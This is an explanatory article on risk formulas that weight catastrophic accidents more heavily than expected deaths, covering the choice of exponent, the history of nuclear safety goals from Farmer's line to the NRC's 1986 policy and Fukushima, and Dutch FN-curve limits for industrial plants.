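# Weighting catastrophes more heavily than expected value: the power-law risk formula and the choice of exponent

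## The formula and what its exponent does

Risk analysts usually measure the danger of an activity by its expected harm. They multiply the probability of each possible outcome by the harm it would do, then add up the results. On this measure, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. A rival rule, with roots in 1970s nuclear engineering, raises the harm to a power above 1 before multiplying it by the probability, so large accidents count for more than their expected deaths.

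In 2007 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described three environmental problems, each with an expected toll of 200 deaths. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people and otherwise kills nobody. The second has a 50% chance of killing 400 people and a 50% chance of killing nobody. The third is certain to kill 200 people. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, by the economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016), quotes the passage and reports Sunstein's view that the government should deal with the first problem first. He holds that losing 200 million people, about two thirds of the US population, would be much more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200.

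Each problem has an expected harm of 200 deaths. A standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by the "value of a statistical life", the amount of money regulators assign to preventing one expected death. Rheinberger and Treich put the figure then used by the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency at about $8 million. At that value, eliminating any one of Sunstein's problems would be worth $1.6 billion, with no premium for the one that could kill most of the country.

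To get a different answer the analyst has to change the formula. Write p for the probability of an outcome and n for the number of deaths in it:

expected harm = sum of p × n

weighted risk R = sum of p × n^k

Weighted risk differs from expected harm only in the exponent k, so the two are equal at k = 1. The table gives R for Sunstein's problems at four values of k, calculated as if a single event caused all the deaths in each outcome.

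| Problem | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths | 4.4 | 200 | about 9,150 | 40 billion |
| 50% chance of 400 deaths | 60 | 200 | 663 | 80,000 |
| 200 certain deaths | 69 | 200 | 577 | 40,000 |

The formula gives Sunstein's ranking when k is above 1 and reverses it when k is below 1. When two risks have the same expected harm and each has only one harmful outcome, the ratio of their weighted risks is the ratio of their death tolls raised to the power k − 1. A toll of 200 million is a million times a toll of 200, so the risk of 200 million deaths is weighted about 16 times as heavily as the 200 certain deaths at k = 1.2, and a million times as heavily at k = 2. If the tolls are 400 and 200, the larger is weighted 15% more heavily at k = 1.2 and twice as heavily at k = 2.

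### Two readings of k

When comparing accidents, the exponent k can be read as the effect of doubling the deaths, which multiplies an accident's weight by 2^k. It also determines how much each death counts within a single accident. Since n^k equals n times n^(k−1), each death in an accident that kills n people counts n^(k−1) times as much as a death on its own. At k = 1.2, a death in an accident that kills ten people counts about 1.6 times as much as a death on its own. The multiple rises to about 4 in an accident that kills 1,000 and about 46 in one that kills 200 million.

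*Catastrophe aversion*, a document from the industrial safety institute ICSI, frames the subject as a comparison between one major accident and many single-death accidents with the same total deaths. The last column below gives the number of single-death accidents that together weigh as much as one accident with 1,000 deaths.

| k | Doubling the deaths multiplies the weight by | Each of the 1,000 deaths counts as | Single-death accidents of equal weight |
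|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.74 | 0.25 | about 250 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 2.30 | 3.98 | about 3,980 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 31.6 | about 31,600 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The column also shows how to interpret R, which is a number of deaths only when k is 1. An accident that kills one person has weight 1 whatever the exponent, so R counts single-death accidents. At k = 1.2, Sunstein's 200-million problem is as bad as about 9,150 separate accidents that each kill one person. It is also exactly as bad as one accident that is certain to kill 2,000 people, because 2,000^1.2 is the same figure.

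Someone who adopts k = 1.2 and acts on it should be willing to accept 2,000 certain deaths to remove a risk with an expected toll of 200. With k = 2, that number rises to 200,000. Any exponent above 1 will sometimes favour the option with more expected deaths, and anyone who uses one has to be prepared to defend that.

The analyst must also decide what counts as one accident. Suppose an explosion at a plant kills 500 people and starts a fire that kills 500 more. At k = 1 the disaster weighs 1,000 whether the analyst counts the explosion and fire as one event or two. At k = 2 it weighs one million if they are counted as one event and half a million if they are counted as two.

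### Why the function is a power

Many functions grow faster than the number of deaths, but only n^k makes the relative weight of two accidents depend solely on the ratio of their sizes. If an accident with 20 deaths weighs 2.3 times as much as one with 10, then an accident with 20,000 deaths must weigh 2.3 times as much as one with 10,000. Comparisons are therefore the same whether the analyst counts deaths singly or in thousands.

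Let w(n) be the weight of an accident with n deaths, and treat n as a continuous quantity. The condition means that multiplying the size by any factor s multiplies the weight by some number g(s) that does not depend on n:

w(s × n) = g(s) × w(n)

Fix the scale by giving a single death the weight 1, so that w(1) = 1. Setting n = 1 in the equation yields g(s) = w(s), and therefore

w(s × n) = w(s) × w(n)

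Now differentiate both sides with respect to s and set s = 1. The result is n × w′(n) = w′(1) × w(n). Call the constant w′(1) by the name k, and rearrange:

w′(n) / w(n) = k / n

Integrating gives ln w(n) = k × ln n, with no added constant because w(1) = 1, so w(n) = n^k. No other smooth function is a solution, so only k is left to choose.

The function w(n) = n + n²/1,000, for example, breaks the condition. Going from 10 deaths to 20 multiplies this weight by 2.02, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 multiplies it by about 3.8. The function is nearly proportional for small accidents and nearly quadratic for very large ones, with the change happening around 1,000 deaths. Anyone proposing it would need to explain why 1,000 is special. The power form needs no such explanation because it has no special size.

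But that is an assumption about values, and the algebra does not justify it. At least two death tolls could be special: one person and everybody. A reader who thinks that going from 4 billion deaths to 8 billion differs in kind from going from 4 to 8 has rejected the condition, and so has no reason to insist on a power law.

### Catastrophe aversion as a dislike of bunching

Rheinberger and Treich define attitudes to catastrophe without an exponent. They compare risks that have the same expected number of deaths but differ in how the deaths bunch together. One risk is more catastrophic than another if it is a mean-preserving spread of the other, which means that it can be made from the milder risk by shifting probability outwards, towards very few deaths and very many, without changing the average. Formally, the average of f(deaths) is never higher under the more catastrophic risk for any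 concave function f (one whose graph never bends upwards).

Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less bunched of two such risks. Catastrophe acceptance is the opposite preference, and catastrophe neutrality is indifference between them. These definitions depend only on the number of deaths, not on who dies or whether the deaths share a cause, place or time. A "catastrophe" need not be enormous, and Rheinberger and Treich explain the definition with an example involving two people.

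The President and the Vice President of the United States have to attend the same ceremony, and any flight crashes with probability p, killing those on board. If they fly together, both die with probability p and otherwise both live. If they fly apart, both die with probability p², exactly one dies with probability 2p(1 − p), and both live with probability (1 − p)². The expected number of deaths is 2p either way. The weighted risks differ:

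together: p × 2^k

apart: 2p(1 − p) + p² × 2^k

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p(1 − p)(2^k − 2), which is positive when k is above 1, zero when k is 1, and negative when k is below 1. An exponent above 1 therefore favours separate planes, which the two leaders do in fact take. With a crash probability of one in a thousand and k = 2, the formula gives 0.004 for flying together and about 0.002 for flying apart. More generally, the graph of n^k bends upwards when k exceeds 1, so spreading probability towards the extremes without changing the mean of n raises the average of n^k.

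Flying together gives a better chance that nobody dies, 1 − p rather than (1 − p)² for flying separately. Rheinberger and Treich recall a case in which this advantage seems to be what matters. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, an unknown one of which is defective. If they split up, one of them is certain to die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, there is one chance in four that they all die; otherwise they all survive. Expected deaths are 1 in both cases. At k = 2 flying together has a weight of 4 and splitting up has a weight of 1, yet Schelling thought that the family should fly together and that society should encourage it. Catastrophe acceptance is therefore not always a numerical mistake, and whether concentrating the risk is bad seems to depend on who is in the group.

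In both travel examples one option is a spread of the other, so every exponent above 1 ranks them the same way. Many real choices are not related like this. Rheinberger and Treich note that a spread always raises the variance of the death toll, but a higher variance does not guarantee a spread, so their definition leaves many pairs of risks unranked. For example, suppose one risk is a 10% chance of 10 deaths, and another combines a 90% chance of one death with a 1-in-10,000 chance of 1,000. Both have an expected harm of 1. At k = 1.2 the first is worse, with a weight of 1.58 against 1.30. At k = 2 the second is far worse, with a weight of about 101 against 10. The order flips near k = 1.4. Two people who are both averse to catastrophe and agree on every probability can therefore disagree about which of these risks to remove, if they use different exponents above 1.

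Rheinberger and Treich's definition differs in one small way from the formula as safety analysts apply it. The definition weights the total number of deaths in the population, whereas an analyst who works from accident frequencies weights each accident separately and adds the results. Suppose 1,000 people each face a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, and k is 2. If a single accident would kill all of them or none, both methods give a weighted risk of 1,000. If each would die in a separate and independent accident, squaring the total gives an average of about 2, while adding accident by accident gives 1. That difference is trivial compared with 1,000, but it becomes large when accidents are frequent. If 1,000 single-death accidents are certain to happen in a year, the weighted risk is 1,000 when the analyst counts them one by one and a million when the analyst squares the year's total.

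### Neglect, extra weight and aversion to income risk

People who call for more attention to catastrophes often have no exponent in mind. They may only think that others overlook large, improbable harms. Sunstein feared that his 200-million problem would in practice come last, because people often neglect risks of this kind. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) proposes a "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle", based partly on the claim that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.

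That complaint supports k = 1. Expected harm already gives 200 million deaths a million times the weight of 200, so an agency that had been ignoring the one-in-a-million risk would correct its error by doing the multiplication. This would rank the problem equal to the other two. Ranking it above them requires Sunstein's separate claim that the loss of 200 million people is more than a million times as bad as the loss of 200, which an exponent above 1 expresses. That claim needs its own reasons, because evidence that people neglect catastrophes does not establish it. One can distinguish the two positions by asking whether the speaker would still favour removing the larger risk once everyone had accepted that the expected deaths were equal.

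The exponent k is easy to confuse with η (the Greek letter eta), the coefficient of relative risk aversion in economics. Many people would rather have a certain $40 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing, although the toss is worth $50 on average. Economists commonly model this preference by giving a person with consumption c the utility c^(1−η)/(1−η). Rheinberger and Treich call n^k a "CRRA" function, for constant relative risk aversion, and also call its exponent a coefficient of relative risk aversion, though the quantity at risk in their function is lives, not consumption. Risk neutrality corresponds to k = 1 but to η = 0.

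Subtracting 1 from k does not give η. Suppose that η is 2, so that utility is −1/c, and consumption starts at 1. Losing a fraction x of consumption then lowers utility by x/(1 − x), a pattern that no fixed k reproduces. Doubling the loss from 1% to 2% multiplies the drop in utility by 2.02, about what an exponent of 1 would give. Doubling it from 25% to 50% multiplies the drop by 3, which would take an exponent of nearly 1.6. As the loss approaches 100%, the drop in utility grows without limit.

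An estimate of η from savings or insurance also does not by itself fix a value for k. Rheinberger and Treich observe that climate economists usually treat society as one representative person whose consumption is at risk, and so assume that society dislikes catastrophes as this person dislikes losing income. A utilitarian planner, who instead adds up the expected utilities of many separate people, is neutral about whether deaths are bunched together, because the sum counts each person's chance of dying but not whether people die together. This holds however strongly each of them dislikes gambling with money.

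## How the exponent entered nuclear safety

In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that public safety depended on recognising every possible accident, making each one very unlikely, and using containment and distance to protect people from the consequences. Engineers could not yet estimate the probability of a reactor accident, so they made pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents and designed against those. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over as the US regulator in the 1970s. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh from August 2025, notes that under the old method nobody directly addressed the question "how safe is safe enough?" Engineers started to give large accidents extra weight when they tried to answer that question with numbers.

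### Farmer's limit line

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority presented a paper on where to build reactors. He proposed that analysts estimate the frequency of each possible accident and compare it with a limit that was lower for larger accidents. He measured an accident's size by how much iodine-131 escaped, in curies (a unit of radioactivity), because this volatile fission product is among the most important in reactor accidents. He also suggested an overall criterion of less than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year.

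Farmer's limit was a line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (1980), a review of ten proposals for limiting technological risk, give its slope as −1.5. For a release of C curies and a constant A, that means:

permitted frequency = A × C^(−1.5)

permitted frequency × C = A × C^(−0.5)

A release 100 times as large had to be 1,000 times as rare, so it could contribute only a tenth as much to the expected release. The permitted frequency times C^1.5 equals A for every release, so all accidents on the line have the same weighted risk if k is 1.5 and harm is measured in curies.

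British papers of 1969 and 1976 gave the line a slope of −1. They calculated risk by assuming accidents in each tenfold band of release, up to some largest release. At a slope of −1, each band contributes the same expected release, so five bands contribute five times as much as one. At Farmer's original slope of −1.5, each band contributes about a third as much as the band below it, so five bands contribute only 1.46 times as much as the smallest alone, and further bands add almost nothing. The choice of largest release therefore affects the calculated risk much more at −1 than at −1.5.

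Farmer's line limits curies, so its exponent of 1.5 is not his judgement of how much worse a death is in a large accident. Griesmeyer and Okrent point out that the number of deaths has to come from a separate analysis of each site and the population around it. Deaths need not be proportional to the release, because acute radiation kills only above a high dose. A release ten times as large could kill far more than ten times as many people. If deaths grew as C^1.5, a line with slope −1.5 in curies would have slope −1 in deaths, and the apparent aversion to catastrophe would disappear.

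Others doubted that a limit on total casualties was useful at all. At the same 1967 symposium, C. A. Adams and C. N. Stone of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board proposed limiting the risk to any one individual instead. They argued that the number of casualties depends on how much radioactive material escapes and under what conditions, and that this uncertainty was far greater than any difference the choice of site could make. The objection is stronger against a formula that raises casualties to a power greater than 1. If an estimate of deaths is ten times too high, the weighted risk is ten times too high at k = 1, but about 32 times too high at k = 1.5.

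### Proposals of the 1970s

American officials began with a single threshold instead of a line. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, where "serious" meant a radiation dose above the limits in the rules for siting reactors. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel that reviews reactor safety for the regulator, proposed the same frequency for accidents about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. A single threshold treats all accidents above it alike, so the permitted frequency is the same for an accident that kills 200 people as for one that kills 20,000.

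The NRC remarked in 1975 that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than a few large ones. This became a standard reason for treating large accidents more strictly, although researchers who later asked people directly to make such choices did not always find this preference. The remark is only about public attitudes, so a regulator who accepts it still has to decide whether to act on them, and how strongly.

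J. Bowen, writing in Britain in the same year, opposed a tighter frequency limit for disasters. He proposed that no single industrial facility should add more than one in 100,000 to anyone's yearly risk of death. For a plant that could cause a catastrophe, he would have kept this limit but asked for much stronger evidence that the plant met it, at about 99% confidence. He argued that a stricter limit would be hard to meet or even to check, and would divert money and attention. He also observed that after a large accident nobody could easily tell whether society had been unlucky or had accepted an analysis that badly underestimated the risk. Bowen's proposal would make such a plant harder to license without treating deaths in a catastrophe as worse than other deaths.

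The Construction Industry Research and Information Association (CIRIA), a British body, published a rule for buildings and bridges in 1977. It made the acceptable yearly risk of collapse inversely proportional to the number of people expected in or near the structure. Taken alone, this is neutral about catastrophe, since a building with ten times as many occupants must be ten times less likely to fall and the expected deaths stay the same. But CIRIA also scaled the limit by a "social criterion factor":

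| Type of structure | Social criterion factor |
|---|---|
| Places of assembly, dams | 0.005 |
| Homes, offices, trade and industry | 0.05 |
| Bridges | 0.5 |
| Towers, masts, offshore structures | 5 |

Under CIRIA's rule, a theatre for 1,000 people has to be 100 times safer than an office for 100. Its permitted risk is ten times lower because of the number of people and ten times lower again because of CIRIA's factor. Between these two buildings, the rule behaves like an exponent of 2. However, a theatre for 1,000 must also be ten times safer than an office for 1,000. No exponent on the number of deaths can produce that difference, because the factor combines the size of a disaster with the kind of place where it happens.

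CIRIA was also uneasy about the attitude that its factors reflected. It noted that society had historically been very averse to the risk of large failures and had spent disproportionate amounts to prevent them. It did not expect to eliminate this aversion and suggested a cap on spending to make it somewhat more rational.

G. H. Kinchin, also of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed limits in 1978 and 1979 on deaths rather than on releases. He set separate limits for immediate deaths and for delayed deaths, which come from cancers years after exposure. For a population, each limit was a curve of frequency against number of deaths. For immediate deaths, he proposed that all reactors together should be about as dangerous as meteorites, and he gave each of an assumed 100 British reactors a hundredth of that risk. The curve for delayed deaths was 30 times more lenient, partly because he thought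 dying years later was preferable to dying at once. The comparison with meteorites does not explain why a death in a large accident should count for more than a death in a small one.

David Okrent and Chris Whipple, at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed something closer to a weighted sum in 1977. They wanted assessors to estimate the risk of every hazardous technology at a high level of confidence, such as 90%, so that uncertainty would count against the operator. Limits on individual risk would depend on whether the activity was essential, beneficial or peripheral to society. The operator would pay a tax on whatever risk remained, and the government would return the money as health insurance or lower taxes. To reflect aversion to large accidents, the tax would include what Griesmeyer and Okrent call "a relatively modest penalty".

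Okrent and Whipple meant this modest penalty for ordinary industrial disasters and did not trust it for the most extreme hazards. They noted that many technologies pose a very large hazard at a very low probability. For these, they wanted a case-by-case decision that depended heavily on how essential the technology was.

### The committee's proposal of 1980

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 prompted official work on numerical goals in the United States. On 16 May the ACRS recommended that the NRC consider adopting them, and the NRC invited the committee to develop the idea. Okrent chaired the ACRS subcommittee that worked on it, and Griesmeyer was a fellow of the committee.

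The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Assessment* (1980), the transcript of a meeting on 1 July, records one of the industry's alternatives. Edwin Zebroski of the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center proposed that the expected time to the next core-damaging accident should be at least 30 years across all US reactors combined. He agreed that this would not be enough if the accident would kill 20,000 people, so he added a requirement of at least 99.9% assurance that such an accident would end without exposing the public to a total dose of one rem (a unit of radiation dose). This controls catastrophes by limiting the chance that core damage leads to public exposure, without giving larger accidents extra weight.

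Zebroski also attacked letting public perception guide regulators, which he compared to mob rule and thought might be bad for safety. Later in the same talk he accepted that perception was a necessary force in regulation, and said that a long period without a frightening accident would reassure people. This dispute matters to the choice of exponent because much of the case for having one relied on what the public would accept.

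The committee sent the NRC its own scheme on 31 October 1980. The report, *An Approach to Quantitative Safety Goals for Nuclear Power Plants*, carried the number NUREG-0739. The committee offered it as a trial approach to focus discussion and expected it to be only a first step. Five "decision rules" made up the scheme:

- limits on how often certain dangerous conditions, such as large-scale melting of the fuel, could occur in the reactor;
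- limits on an individual's risk of early death or of delayed death from cancer;
- limits on the total early and delayed deaths in society;
- a test of whether further safety improvements were worth their cost;
- "a small element of risk aversion" for rare accidents with many early deaths.

The limits on dangerous conditions, individual risk and societal risk each had two levels. A plant above the upper level was unacceptable, and the lower level was the goal. For large-scale fuel melting, the goal was a chance of one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

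The committee based the limits for society on a comparison with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10^10 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which a 1,000-megawatt reactor running continuously produces in about 14 months. For delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant, the committee set the upper limit at 10 per 10^10 kilowatt-hours, the bottom of the coal range, and the goal at 2. It divided both figures by five for early deaths, giving an upper limit of 2 and a goal of 0.4.

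The limits for early deaths applied to "equivalent" deaths, and the number 1.2 was used to calculate them. The NRC history calls this number a "risk aversion coefficient". It makes sense as an exponent. A plain multiplier of 1.2 would add 20% to every early death whether one person died or 1,000, whereas the committee wanted a rare accident with many deaths to count for more than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents that kill one or two people each. On this reading:

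equivalent early deaths = sum of frequency × n^1.2

The committee proposed an exponent of 1 for delayed deaths, so each calculated cancer death would count as one death, however many an accident caused. If a reactor accident killed few people at once but thousands through cancer over the following decades, the extra weight on catastrophes would hardly affect its score.

The exponent's stated purpose was to give reactor designers and operators an incentive to reduce the catastrophic potential of accidents. Counting expected harm already gives them that incentive, so an exponent above 1 needs a further reason. Griesmeyer and Okrent come closer to giving one when they write that society can usually plan for large but steady yearly losses, whereas it might not recover from a catastrophe. They add that people will always lack confidence in estimates for rare, severe accidents, because there is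 no historical record to compare them with.

Because the exponent applied only to early deaths, it most strongly rewarded building reactors away from people, along with anything else that kept lethal doses away from crowds. Griesmeyer and Okrent note that remote siting is especially effective at reducing early deaths, but that choosing a better site does much less to reduce later cancers in the populous eastern United States.

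### One accident worked through the 1980 rules

Suppose a hypothetical reactor has a one in 100,000 chance, for each 10^10 kilowatt-hours it produces, of an accident that kills 1,000 people early and 5,000 later through cancer. The expected early deaths are 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01. Since 1,000^1.2 is about 3,980, the equivalent early deaths are about 0.04, a tenth of the goal of 0.4, so this accident alone would not put the plant over the goal. The expected delayed deaths are 0.05, against a goal of 2.

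The committee's cost test would still apply after the plant had met its goals. The committee tentatively proposed that an operator should spend up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and up to $5 million for each equivalent early death averted. Leaving property aside, a modification that removed the whole accident would be worth up to:

0.0398 × $5 million + 0.05 × $1 million = about $249,000

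This is the value for each 10^10 kilowatt-hours. With an exponent of 1, the first term would be $50,000 and the total $100,000. The reactor would produce about 26 times as much electricity over 30 years of continuous running, so the higher exponent would raise the justified spending from about $2.6 million to $6.5 million. That increase could determine whether the operator had to install a safety system that cost $4 million.

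In that accident, preventing each early death is worth about $20 million, against $1 million for each cancer death. The distinction between early and delayed deaths supplies a factor of five, and the exponent supplies a factor of four. The exponent becomes the larger factor only when an accident kills more than 3,125 people early, because 3,125^0.2 is 5. For most conceivable accidents, therefore, the committee's preference for preventing early deaths over delayed ones affected the result more than its aversion to catastrophe did.

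The goal of 0.4 can also be turned into a line like Farmer's. If a plant could have only one kind of accident, the highest frequency that met the goal would be 0.4 divided by n^1.2:

| Early deaths in the accident | Equivalent early deaths | Highest frequency per 10^10 kWh | Expected early deaths at that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 1 in 40 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 251 | 1 in 630 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 3,981 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 |
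| 10,000 | 63,096 | 1 in 158,000 | 0.06 |

On logarithmic scales these frequencies fall with a slope of −1.2, between the slopes of Farmer's original line and the later British version. The committee applied the limit to the sum of equivalent deaths from all of a plant's possible accidents, so ten kinds of accident that each reached the frequency in the table would together exceed the goal tenfold.

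A larger exponent does not always make a rule stricter. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed a goal of 0.1 deaths per year for each 1,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, with no extra weight for large accidents. For a reactor running continuously, this is about 0.11 deaths per 10^10 kilowatt-hours. A plant whose only possible accident would cause 100 early deaths could meet the committee's goal with 0.16 expected deaths per 10^10 kilowatt-hours, but it would fail the industry's. The committee's goal is stricter only when the accident would kill more than about 530 people. The required level of safety depends on the limit as well as on k, so a regulator who wanted to guard against catastrophes could lower a limit on expected deaths instead of raising k.

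### What the NRC adopted

The committee's scheme was one of many. At its workshop on developing a safety goal, the NRC used NUREG-0739 as an example of how the ideas could be applied. By June 1982 Solomon and Nelson (1982), at the RAND Corporation, had about 90 safety criteria and goals to assess. The NRC issued a policy statement for evaluation in 1983. It treated risk aversion as a separate question when it discussed public comments in NUREG-0880 Revision 1. The final goals, issued in 1986, contain no exponent.

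The 1986 statement sets two general goals. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by "viable competing technologies", and should not add significantly to other societal risks. The NRC uses two numerical health objectives to judge whether a plant meets these goals. The average risk of early death for people within one mile of the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from other accidents, and the average risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

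Neither objective considers whether deaths happen together or separately. The average individual risk within a mile is the expected number of deaths there divided by the number of residents. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of each of two plants. One plant has a yearly chance of one in a million of killing all of them, and the other has a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of killing one of them. The average risk is one in a million at both plants. With an exponent of 1.2, the plant that could kill all 1,000 residents would score about four times as high as the other.

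The objectives do not even account for the total number of expected deaths. If ten times as many people lived around a plant and each faced the same risk as before, expected deaths would be ten times higher. A formula with k = 1 would reflect that increase, but the average risk would not change. Although the second general goal refers to society, the numbers the NRC uses to test it measure the risk to an average neighbour.

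The NRC explains that the policy statement was also not a regulation, though it influenced several regulatory actions, most importantly the development of guidelines for analysing whether to require improvements at existing plants. According to the 2025 history, the committee's 1980 goals were the basis for the NRC's later work on its policy. This refers to the project of setting numerical goals, and the NRC did not necessarily adopt every part of the committee's scheme.

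The NRC therefore never adopted a "nuclear risk formula". The name refers to an advisory committee's proposal to apply an exponent of 1.2 to early deaths only. Griesmeyer and Okrent report no other regulator using such a formula in 1980 either, and present all ten schemes in their review as proposals. Some national authorities have since set limits on accident frequency that fall more than proportionally as accident size increases, but such a limit is not a weighted sum of all the harm a plant might do.

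### The question after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. On 1 December 2015 an ACRS subcommittee met to discuss whether the accident called for a revised safety goal for society. The meeting transcript, the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee* (2015), opens with a talk by Vinod Mubayi of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who gave his personal views.

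Mubayi saw a paradox in the Fukushima accident. Its radiation had caused no early deaths, and the studies he had seen predicted no measurable increase in cancer. The accident therefore met the NRC's health objectives even if one treated it as certain to happen. Yet 90,000 to 100,000 people had been relocated for the long term, and estimates of the recovery cost ranged from $50 billion to $76 billion. He also cited press reports of about 1,000 deaths from the stress of evacuation, mostly among older people, though he called that evidence anecdotal.

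Part of the explanation is that analysts assume an evacuation when they calculate radiation deaths. Mubayi recalled that a draft of a major NRC risk study assumed 90% or 95% of the population would leave, and that the final version raised the figure to 99.5%, which made the results look better. Later research also suggested that severe accidents develop over many hours, leaving more time to escape. In the calculation for the area close to the plant, people who have left receive no further dose, so the number of early deaths falls to almost zero.

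The 1980 exponent would not have resolved Mubayi's paradox, because it applied only to early deaths, and zero raised to the power 1.2 is still zero. The committee's cost test would still have counted the accident's economic damage, because the committee proposed spending up to twice the expected reduction in economic loss. If an accident that costs $50 billion has one chance in 100,000 for each 10^10 kilowatt-hours, the expected loss is $500,000, and preventing it would justify spending $1 million. In 1980 prices that is about $350,000, more than the $249,000 for the invented accident with 1,000 early deaths and 5,000 cancers. Because it counts property damage, the 1980 scheme can give more weight to an accident that kills nobody directly than to one that kills thousands.

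Mubayi asked whether objectives based only on radiation deaths addressed the relevant risk. To find a more meaningful goal, he suggested looking at hurricanes, earthquakes and floods, which also force many people from their homes. Another speaker, Vicki Bier of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was there to discuss how to evaluate the disruption that severe accidents cause. The meeting reopened the question of societal risk, but Mubayi's challenge was about which harms to count, and changing k would not answer it. In the 2025 history, the 1986 statement is still the basis of the NRC's safety goal policy.

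Fukushima also drew attention to accidents that involve several reactors at once. *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants* (Kim and Kim, 2018) describes a gradually emerging discussion of safety goals for groups of reactors and for whole sites. With an exponent above 1, the result depends on whether accidents are counted by reactor or by site, just as it depended on whether the explosion and fire were counted as one event or two. If three reactors fail together and each release kills 1,000 different people, the weight at k = 1.2 is about 25% higher when the failures are counted as one accident than when they are counted as three. An analyst who assessed each reactor separately would also miss that one earthquake could disable all three.

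## Frequency limits that tighten with the size of the accident

The ACRS proposal of 1980 limited the total weighted deaths from all of a reactor's possible accidents. Regulators of chemical plants and dangerous-goods transport have more often set a separate limit on the frequency of accidents at each size, with lower limits for larger accidents. Rheinberger and Treich call this the most common way to regulate societal risk. Farmer's line worked the same way, but it measured accidents in curies. The later limits count deaths, so their slope can reflect a judgement about how much worse a large accident is than a small one.

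### From a list of accidents to a curve

Suppose a hypothetical chemical plant could have three kinds of accident:

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per million years | Accidents with at least this many deaths, per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at the loading bay | 3 | 50 | 52.1 |
| Tank explosion | 20 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Toxic cloud | 150 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column gives the FN curve. The analyst builds it by sorting the accidents from most deaths to fewest and keeping a running total of their frequencies. *Beurteilungskriterien zur Störfallverordnung (StFV)* (Hösli, Gerber et al., 2018), the Swiss guidance on major accidents, prescribes this procedure. The frequency F at 20 deaths is 2.1 because the toxic cloud also kills at least 20 people. The curve is a staircase, with F staying at 0.1 from 21 to 150 deaths and then dropping to zero.

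A criterion line is a formula for the highest permitted F at each number of deaths. With the steepness written as s, the version in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, is:

permitted F = C / n^s

The constant C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. On logarithmic scales the formula gives a straight line with slope −s. A plant meets the criterion if its curve is nowhere above the line. The line falls along each flat step of the curve, so the analyst only has to check the death tolls in the list.

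At s = 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, which TU Delft calls risk neutral. At s = 2 they must be 100 times as rare.

### The Dutch line

The Dutch line for industrial plants has C = 0.001 per year and s = 2. It permits 111 accidents per million years with 3 or more deaths, 2.5 with 20 or more, and 0.044 with 150 or more. The hypothetical plant's curve is below the line at 3 and 20 deaths, but at 150 it is 2.25 times the limit. The toxic cloud puts the plant over the limit, although it accounts for 7% of the expected deaths.

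A slope of −2 can come from a rule about standard deviations. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a national limit for each hazardous activity: the expected yearly deaths plus three standard deviations should not exceed a fixed number. Suppose there are M identical plants, and each has a small yearly probability p of an accident that kills n people. The standard deviation of the national death toll is then about n × √(M × p). For large, rare accidents the expected deaths are small by comparison, so the rule is roughly:

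3 × n × √(M × p) ≤ limit

Solving for p gives:

p ≤ (limit / 3)² / (M × n²)

With 1,000 plants and a limit of 3 deaths, this gives 0.001/n², which is the Dutch line. The permitted probability falls with the square of n because p is under the square root and n is outside it. The exponent of 2 therefore follows from the derivation, without any judgement that each death in a 100-death accident is 100 times as bad as a death on its own.

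TU Delft describes the line as a reference for the authorities, not a strict prohibition. They had to justify accepting a plant's risk whether it was above or below the line. Dutch officials call the line the "orientation value" and apply it to "group risk", which a provincial ordinance in the Dutch official gazette (Officiële bekendmakingen, 2023) defines as the chance that an accident kills ten or more people.

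A new Environment and Planning Act changed the national approach in January 2024. According to NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety, authorities still test individual risk but no longer test group risk. Instead, planners have to consider protecting people in "attention areas", which are zones around a hazard for fire, explosion and toxic clouds. NIPV explains that the government had concluded the FN curve fitted poorly with how officials and citizens think about risk.

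The new zones drop the trade-off between frequency and size. The effects of the largest accidents determine the edge of each zone, so an operator cannot shrink the zone by making those accidents rarer. *Zusammenstellung, Prüfung und Bewertung von Verfahren zur Analyse von Gefahren* (Jung, Kühnert and colleagues, 2026), a report for the German environment agency, attributes this criticism to RIVM, the Dutch public health institute.

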